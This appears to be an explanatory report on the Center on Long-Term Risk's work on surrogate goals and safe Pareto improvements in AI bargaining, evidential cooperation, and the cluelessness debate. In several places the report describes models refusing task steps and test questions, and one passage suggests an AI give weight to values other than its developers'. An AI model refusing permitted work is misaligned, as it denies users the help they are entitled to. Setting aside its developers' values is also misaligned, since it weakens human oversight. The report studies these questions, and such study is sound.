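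To avoid this, a merchant would have to work out how the caravan should respond if toy weapons did not exist, and stick to that policy. Kovarik could not see how people or institutions would commit to this, but thought it more realistic for a very powerful AI. An AI that changes its own goals has an advantage here, because the new goals will guide all its later choices. The objection is more serious for a company that spends years training AIs knowing that they will have surrogate goals.

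CLR has tried to define how an agent's demands must stay fixed when it uses an SPI, and has described two standards. Under "participation independence", the agent makes the same demands as it would if its counterpart refused to take part in the SPI. Under "foreknowledge independence", it makes the same demands as it would if it had known about the refusal before setting them. An AI might demand 60% whether or not the other side takes part, but have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the other side would refuse. That AI meets the first standard but not the second. CLR has not settled whether the second is necessary. If it is, developers may have to give an AI its surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining commitments.

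Capable AIs might also work all this out for themselves. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks they will probably use SPIs by default, but it sees a role for its work because early AIs, or the people directing them, could make a hasty commitment that rules SPIs out for good. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues, more optimistically, that a superintelligence would have little trouble with such races. Its author reported a potentially fatal flaw within days and now defends the solution only where the two sides' demands overlap slightly. Even a sound solution would have to arrive before the first binding commitments, and Kokotajlo argues that agents have an incentive to make those too early.

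### Surrogate goals in language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues report what they believe are the first experiments on the idea. CLR paid for part of the work. The surrogate goal was to stop other people from burning their own money. In one of the 101 scenarios, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours unless a restaurant owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the money that spreading the rumours would have cost. The model should give in to both threats equally often.

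The researchers tried four methods:

- a prompt that explains surrogate goals and asks the model to adopt one
- fine-tuning the model to answer surrogate threats as it answers ordinary ones
- a three-step procedure that detects a surrogate threat, translates it into the ordinary threat, and gives only the translation to the model that decides
- the same procedure with a model fine-tuned to do the translating

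Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour most closely, the three-step procedure was a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. But the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, which often refused to do the translation step, leaving usable answers for just 55 scenarios. This makes the comparison between the two best methods imperfect.

The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. The team wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn without anyone making a threat. The procedure changed the models' choices there by roughly 1–5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning and over 10% for the simple prompt when the model could not reason first. The simple prompt also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on standard tests of ability, apparently because the model refused more questions.

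Another advantage of the procedure is that the model making the decision never learns that the threat is harmless, so it has no reason to become tougher. But its owner does know and could still choose a tougher model, which is Kovarik's worry.

The experiments leave out much of what makes real bargaining difficult. The models could only give in or refuse, and no threatener had to decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal. The models' ordinary behaviour was also odd in early trials: some never gave in to threats, and even strong models often gave in to pointless ones. The researchers had to write longer prompts to correct this. The fine-tuning dates from April 2024, and the models are several generations old.

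### The 2026 agenda

CLR now wants to find out whether AIs are likely to rule out SPIs by mistake. It plans to test whether models recommend rash commitments, overlook an SPI that would clearly help, or misjudge which theoretical questions experts have settled. The tests would start with ordinary conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents. CLR expects clear failures in only a small share of high-stakes cases, and it is unsure how much it can learn about later models by testing today's.

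CLR is also looking for ordinary safety rules that could prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. For example, a developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs had killed everyone who could approve, the AI would be stuck with its existing goals. CLR suggests an exception for surrogate goals when nobody is left to ask. It plans to collect such cases and use them to persuade AI companies to keep the option open where doing so would be only a small burden.

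The third part of the agenda is about handing some of this research to AI. CLR's informal impression is that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, even with a lot of background material. It is developing a benchmark to track their progress, which it plans to keep private for now, partly because better conceptual reasoning could also have harmful uses.

The evaluations are at an early stage. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes a workflow, next steps and a rough standard for what counts as an unambiguous failure. The announcement invites collaborators to a private code repository but gives no results. CLR has also considered whether promoting SPIs could backfire, for instance by delaying commitments that would have supported them.

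### Cooperation without contact

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) concerns agents that will never meet or communicate. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (Chi and Aldred, 2024) describes it as a proposed way for such agents to get more of what they value by helping one another. Oesterheld introduced the idea in 2017 under the name "multiverse-wide superrationality".

The argument starts from the size of the universe, which is probably much larger than the part we can observe and may be infinite. If so, it probably contains many agents who reason much as we do but have different values. Their decisions would then be correlated with ours, just as two calculators of the same model give the same answer to the same sum without being connected.

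Whether the correlation matters depends on how one should make decisions. Under causal decision theory, only an action's effects count, and we cannot affect these agents, so the correlation is irrelevant. Evidential decision theory ranks actions by how good we would expect the world to be if we learned we had chosen them. If I help agents with other values, that is evidence that agents like me elsewhere are doing the same, and some of them will be promoting my values. Functional decision theory, which treats a choice as the output of a procedure that others may also be running, can support a similar conclusion.

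Suppose each of two agents can spend its resources on its own values, for a gain of 10, or compromise and produce 7 for its own values and 7 for the other agent's. If their choices are perfectly correlated, each gets 14 when they compromise and 10 when they are selfish. If their choices are uncorrelated, an agent that compromises gets 3 less than it would by being selfish. Between these extremes, an agent gains by compromising if doing so makes the other's compromise more likely by at least 3/7, or about 43 percentage points.

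Few agents are that similar, but a large universe may contain enough of them to make compromise worthwhile even if the links between their choices and mine are weak. Suppose there are 1,000 agents with the other values, and my compromising raises the chance that each of them compromises by one percentage point. The expected gain for my values is then 7 × 10 = 70. However, there may also be 1,000 other agents who share my values, and each of them gives up 3 by compromising. If their choices are linked to mine just as strongly, the expected loss, including my own, is 3 × 11 = 33, so compromising is still worthwhile. If the link to them is three times as strong, the loss is 3 × 31 = 93, which exceeds the gain. The case for ECL therefore depends on whether my choice is strong enough evidence about what agents who disagree with me will do, compared with those who share my values.

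Nobody knows how to measure these correlations, and someone who accepts causal decision theory will reject the argument however strong they are. The argument also requires agents to care about what happens far beyond their reach and to have some idea of what the others value. Learning more about the others does not always help, because the more an agent knows about what they have done, the less evidence its own choice gives it about them.

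If the argument is right, an AI permanently committed to causal decision theory would miss large gains, but if it is wrong, an AI that acts on it would give resources away for nothing. Developers therefore have a reason not to lock in an AI's decision theory before anyone understands the question well. An AI that accepts the argument should also give some weight to values other than its developers', particularly where promoting them takes few resources.

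ECL has become less prominent at CLR. CLR's December 2022 fundraiser mentioned it, but the trustees' report for 2024 and the plan of February 2025 do not. CLR's *Overview* of the subject says that ECL is not a current research priority.

CLR still covered the wider subject in its December 2025 review, where it wrote about "acausal safety". The term covers mistakes AIs could make in dealings with agents they can reason about but never contact. One example is acausal trade, in which each side acts on its predictions of the other. Kokotajlo thought commitment races could be especially intense in such dealings, because an agent that others can predict cannot bluff and may face pressure to commit before it has thought for long.

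The overseer's manual that CLR had planned for 2024 is part of this work. CLR's 2025 write-ups from it were about preventing high-stakes mistakes in acausal trade, and included a public post on ways AIs might need to be "wiser" to avoid them. For 2026, CLR was considering combining its SPI proposals to AI companies with efforts to get AIs to think about "open-minded decision theory".

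## Whether work on s-risks can be known to help

Work meant to reduce s-risks could also increase them. In the 2024 agenda, Taylor proposed studying whether training a model to resist exploitation makes it more punitive. Resistance looks useful because an AI that gives in easily invites threats. But a model might learn to resist by retaliating harshly, and two powerful AIs that both do so could escalate a small dispute into a catastrophe. Taylor also asked whether developers can improve a model's ability to cooperate without improving its ability to escalate.

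The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) uses the term "s-risk macrostrategy" for the study of which interventions reduce s-risk, which might increase it, and what CLR has overlooked so far. In their report for 2024, CLR's trustees listed uncertainty about the best research directions as a key risk, which they manage by reviewing plans and consulting outsiders. Several CLR researchers had come to think this uncertainty was a much more serious problem than the trustees described.

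### The argument for cluelessness

Everyone in this debate agrees that the long-term effects of an action are uncertain. The usual response is to give each possible outcome a best-guess probability and value, however rough, and choose the action with the highest expected value. DiGiovanni's 2025 sequence *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance* argues that this approach often isn't justified. DiGiovanni later restated the argument as three premises.

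The normative premise is that people who want to help everyone, wherever and whenever they live, need more than a rule of thumb to prefer one action to another on those grounds. They must have reason to expect that an idealized version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give the preferred action the higher expected value.

According to the conceptual premise, they have no such reason if their picture of the consequences is so vague that they can't say whether the idealized value would be higher, lower or exactly equal. *Should you go with your best guess?* (DiGiovanni, 2025), which draws on earlier writing with Clifton, defends leaving such questions open. The objection to precise numbers is that they are arbitrary when the evidence gives no reason to pick one over many others.

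The empirical premise is that our picture of the far future is this vague. "Misaligned AIs take over" covers futures with very different amounts of suffering, and there are other possibilities nobody has thought of. DiGiovanni also notes that effective altruists have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their earlier conclusions. Assuming that the unknown effects cancel out doesn't help, because the possibilities people think of are probably a biased sample, and we can't treat the bias as zero just because we don't know its direction.

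If all three premises hold, nobody has impartial grounds to prefer any action to any other. Other reasons for acting remain, such as honesty or compassion.

One objection is that the argument would also undermine everyday decisions, since people overlook things in those too. DiGiovanni replies that in everyday life we understand the relevant mechanisms well or have a record of success in similar cases, and that neither is true of the world after superintelligence. But this is a difference of degree, so someone could accept the first two premises and still think we know enough about some intervention to favour it.

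Another objection is that people who commit to precise probabilities do better. *Winning isn't enough* (Clifton and DiGiovanni, 2024) argued that this does little to settle the question. A person can avoid choices that guarantee a loss by acting as if they had precise probabilities, but many different sets of probabilities would achieve this. People with imprecise beliefs can also avoid sure losses if they choose their plans carefully.

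Track records can't show whether the work helps either. Nobody has observed whether an attempt to prevent an AI catastrophe improved the long-run future, and if an attempt fails, there may be no second one. Past success in other areas is evidence only if similar mechanisms are at work. Clifton and DiGiovanni concluded that people have to choose their beliefs partly by principles such as simplicity, and they favoured suspending judgment where such principles don't lead to an answer. That defends imprecise beliefs against one objection, but someone who finds precise probabilities compelling in their own right can keep using them without inconsistency.

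### When the range includes zero

Suppose the training that helps a model resist exploitation lowers expected suffering by 6 units by discouraging threats, but raises it by somewhere between 1 and 9 units by making the model more punitive. The total effect then lies between a fall of 5 units and a rise of 3.

Averaging doesn't settle the matter, because the result depends on which quantity is assumed to be evenly distributed. If every harm between 1 and 9 is equally likely, the average harm is 5, so the training lowers expected suffering by 1. If every value of the harm squared, from 1 to 81, is equally likely, the average harm is about 6.07, and the training slightly increases expected suffering. Clifton made this kind of point in a forum comment, asking why one should spread belief evenly over an unfamiliar quantity F and not over F². Clifton added that most real cases don't call for beliefs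 as imprecise as in that example.

In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), DiGiovanni keeps the full range of plausible ways to fill in the missing detail, and ranks one option above another only if it does better under all of them. This is close to a rule called maximality, which excludes an option only if some alternative beats it on every probability distribution one takes seriously. The training does better under some ways of filling in the detail and doing nothing does better under others, so neither option ranks higher.

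Being unranked is different from being tied. If the training also prevented one further unit of suffering for certain, that would break a tie in its favour. But here it would only shift the range of possible changes in suffering to between a fall of 6 units and a rise of 2, so the two options would still be unranked.

Other rules do give an answer, but their answers differ. Doing nothing is better under a rule that compares only the worst expected results, because the training might add 3 units. The training is better under a rule that minimizes the greatest possible regret, because doing nothing might forgo a reduction of 5.

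### Disagreement within CLR

By January 2025, Clifton had accepted that we are clueless about whether interventions against s-risks reduce total suffering, and thought the same might be true of attempts to improve total welfare generally. The other conceptual researchers, DiGiovanni, Anni Leskelä and Nicolas Macé, had reached a similar view. The rest of the staff and the board had not, and Clifton concluded that it made no sense to keep leading CLR.

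Clifton moved part-time to Polaris Ventures, now Macroscopic, to lead its grantmaking on animal welfare. Polaris's views on cluelessness had not changed either; it was starting some small-scale animal welfare grants to spread its giving across different worldviews.

In the comments on the announcement, a reader asked why animal welfare looked better. Clifton gave some weight to the view that one should ignore reasons one has no idea how to weigh, such as very long-run effects. That leaves near-term effects, on which animal welfare seemed strongest. Reasons that don't depend on consequences, such as a duty to fight the worst ongoing injustices, also seemed to favour it. But Clifton found it hard to give the first view a satisfying theoretical basis, and was not confident that animal welfare work avoided the problem. A campaign for farmed animals also has long-run effects that may be just as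 hard to judge.

Taylor and Cook replied in the same announcement that they took these arguments seriously. They agreed that CLR is probably unaware of many important considerations, and that s-risk work is especially hard to make robust because the outcomes it tries to prevent are unlikely. They remained convinced that CLR should continue, but did not say which premise they rejected.

Most of the other comments were sympathetic, and one called Clifton's departure "a huge loss for the field of AI safety". The main disagreement came from a reader who thought that people have a negligible influence on astronomically good or bad futures, so an action's effects over the first hundred years approximate its total effects well. If so, cluelessness about the far future would matter little, but there would also be little point in working on s-risks.

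### Building skills for later

Taylor's 2024 agenda already contained one practical response to uncertainty, based on a distinction from Allan Dafoe, who writes about AI governance. On the "product model", research is valuable because it resolves specific questions. CLR's products might be precise definitions of dangerous traits, tests for them, or advice to developers on how to avoid them. On the "field-building model", research is valuable because it improves the people who do it.

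Taylor was more optimistic about the field-building model. Findings on current models might not apply to much more powerful ones, and CLR would probably learn something within a few years that forced a major change of direction. The team therefore prioritized building its research skills over refinements such as finding the best prompt for a current model. In the plan for 2025, which took the same approach, Taylor and Cook called the experiments on language models "capacity-building research".

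When CLR moved from measuring traits to studying personas, its experience with language models remained useful. But CLR loses skills when the people who have them leave, and Taylor, who wrote the agenda, left in August 2025.

Building capacity is a good answer to ordinary uncertainty, because skills are useful under many plans, but it is a weaker answer to cluelessness. A skill reduces s-risk only if someone later uses it well, and if nobody can tell which uses help, the value of the skill is unclear too. For example, experiments that teach researchers to suppress a trait could also teach others to produce it. *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* nevertheless expresses doubt that the problem extends to learning and to building capacity with little immediate effect on the world, though it gives reasons on both sides. DiGiovanni has also described saving resources until the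 situation is clearer as an option for people who accept part of the argument.

### Strategic readiness

CLR's other answer is to work out the conditions under which an intervention would reliably help. Taylor and Cook planned to do this by modelling the effects of interventions, planning for different scenarios and "nearcasting", which here means working out how near-term AI progress could interact with the ways s-risks might arise. By the summer, CLR described the aim as "concrete decision tools" for choosing interventions and deciding when to use them. The main purpose was to support its empirical work so that, for example, an attempt to remove spite from an AI would not make things worse in some other way. Matt Hampton, one of the four summer fellows in 2025, worked on this agenda.

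In the example above, the training reduces expected suffering as long as the added punitiveness increases it by less than 6 units. Suppose tests showed that, for a certain kind of model, this increase was between 1 and 4 units. On every plausible estimate, the training would then reduce expected suffering overall, by 2 to 5 units. CLR could recommend it for those models and wait on the others.

But tests can only limit effects that someone has thought to test for. If effects nobody has thought of could add or remove another 4 units, the range widens again, from a fall of 9 to a rise of 2. Strategic readiness can therefore deal with known ways of backfiring and may reveal new ones, but it does not by itself answer the objection that the unknown effects are large.

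A reader of *Winning isn't enough* suggested a reason to do this kind of research anyway. Suppose you can't tell whether a donation would do good, but you can look for new evidence and advise a donor based on what you find. Doing so seems better than looking and giving no advice, even if you remain clueless about the donation overall. DiGiovanni replied that this does not show that the research is better than none, because the research has effects of its own. For instance, CLR's work on readiness could draw attention to a dangerous idea or take researchers away from more useful work.

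Outsiders will find it difficult to judge how far CLR has got. In December 2025 CLR said that it had developed frameworks for deciding when and how to intervene, but that much of the research was not public. It pointed readers to one memo summarizing earlier internal work on what makes an intervention "robust". It planned to study in 2026 when its work on personas and SPIs would be safe to put into practice, and which developments would show that it was time to do so. It also wanted to hire a researcher to continue the work. CLR's website now has research agendas for personas and SPIs, but none for strategic readiness.

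Some of the secrecy may be sensible, since a detailed account of how an intervention backfires could help someone cause harm. But it also prevents anyone outside CLR from checking whether its tests for a robust intervention would have stopped a bad one. CLR has not published a case in which it changed or dropped a project because of the frameworks.

### Later replies from philosophers and others

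The argument has since drawn much wider attention. The EA Forum devoted its *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) to it in August 2026, and the associated competition drew 76 essays, according to Will Aldred's announcement of the *Results* (2026). The judges were Clifton, DiGiovanni and the philosopher Andreas Mogensen. They saw promise in the winning essays but said they had not significantly changed their minds, and they did not award a prize of up to $50,000 for an outstanding entry. Two of the three had helped develop the argument, so the judges' verdict is not strong evidence that the replies fail.

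Elliott Thornley, who won first place, argued that even people who accept imprecise probabilities can rule some options out. Suppose an employee of an AI company takes two views of the future seriously. On the first, staying at the company reduces suffering by 10 units and leaving to campaign for a pause increases it by 4. On the second, staying increases suffering by 4 units and leaving reduces it by 10. A third option reduces suffering by 1 unit on either view. Tossing a coin to decide between staying and leaving gives an expected reduction of 3 units on either view, so it is better than the third option on both. That would be enough to refute the claim that no preference is ever justified.

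Clifton was reluctant to prefer the coin toss because, once the coin has landed, the employee must either stay or leave, and neither is better than the third option on both views. Clifton also thought an option that looks best on one view and terrible on another has only weak support, so a person could reasonably follow common-sense morality instead.

Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, proposed degrees of preference instead of a yes-or-no verdict. One of the formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. In the earlier example, the training has a midpoint of a 1-unit fall and a half-width of 4. Doing nothing has zero for both, so the formula gives 0.25, a mild preference for the training. Vinding suggested that research and building flexible resources might do well by such a measure, which would support much of what CLR does.

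However, Clifton pointed out a serious flaw in the formula: the option it favours can change when one adds background events that are the same whichever option one chooses. Suppose there are three plausible views, on which the training changes suffering by −5, +3 and 0. The midpoint is −1, so the formula favours the training. Now add unrelated events that change suffering by 0, +10 and −10 on those same views. The totals with the training are −5, +13 and −10, with a midpoint of +1.5. Without it they are 0, +10 and −10, with a midpoint of 0. The formula now favours doing nothing, although the training's effects have not changed.

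*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* argues, less technically, that the world is full of difficult questions and that it would be premature to treat them as beyond further inquiry. This is a fair warning against giving up. But DiGiovanni's claim is about what the evidence supports now, and someone can accept it and still look for better evidence.

The proposal closest to Clifton's own reasons is "bracketing", which makes precise the idea of setting aside the effects one is clueless about. In the "bottom-up" version, defended in the other second-placed essay, one asks whether an action is better or worse for each person and adds up only the clear answers. If a donation clearly helps a child today and its effects on everyone else are unclear, only the child's interests count. DiGiovanni (2025) also proposed a version, in *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing*.

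Bracketing is harder to apply to future people. Suppose Alice will have a happy life if you choose one action and will never exist if you choose the other. If not existing counts as zero welfare, Alice has a clear interest in the first action, and so does everyone else whose existence depends on it. Clifton noted that adding up their interests could bring back the cluelessness that bracketing was supposed to remove. One could treat such comparisons as unclear and leave these people out, but that fits badly with a theory based on what each person has at stake.

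Even if bracketing works, it would probably not justify CLR's mission to someone who accepts the rest of the argument. The main benefits of s-risk work are in the far future, and bracketing would most likely set those effects aside. To defend the work, CLR needs a reason to think that at least some of its long-run effects are clear enough to count.
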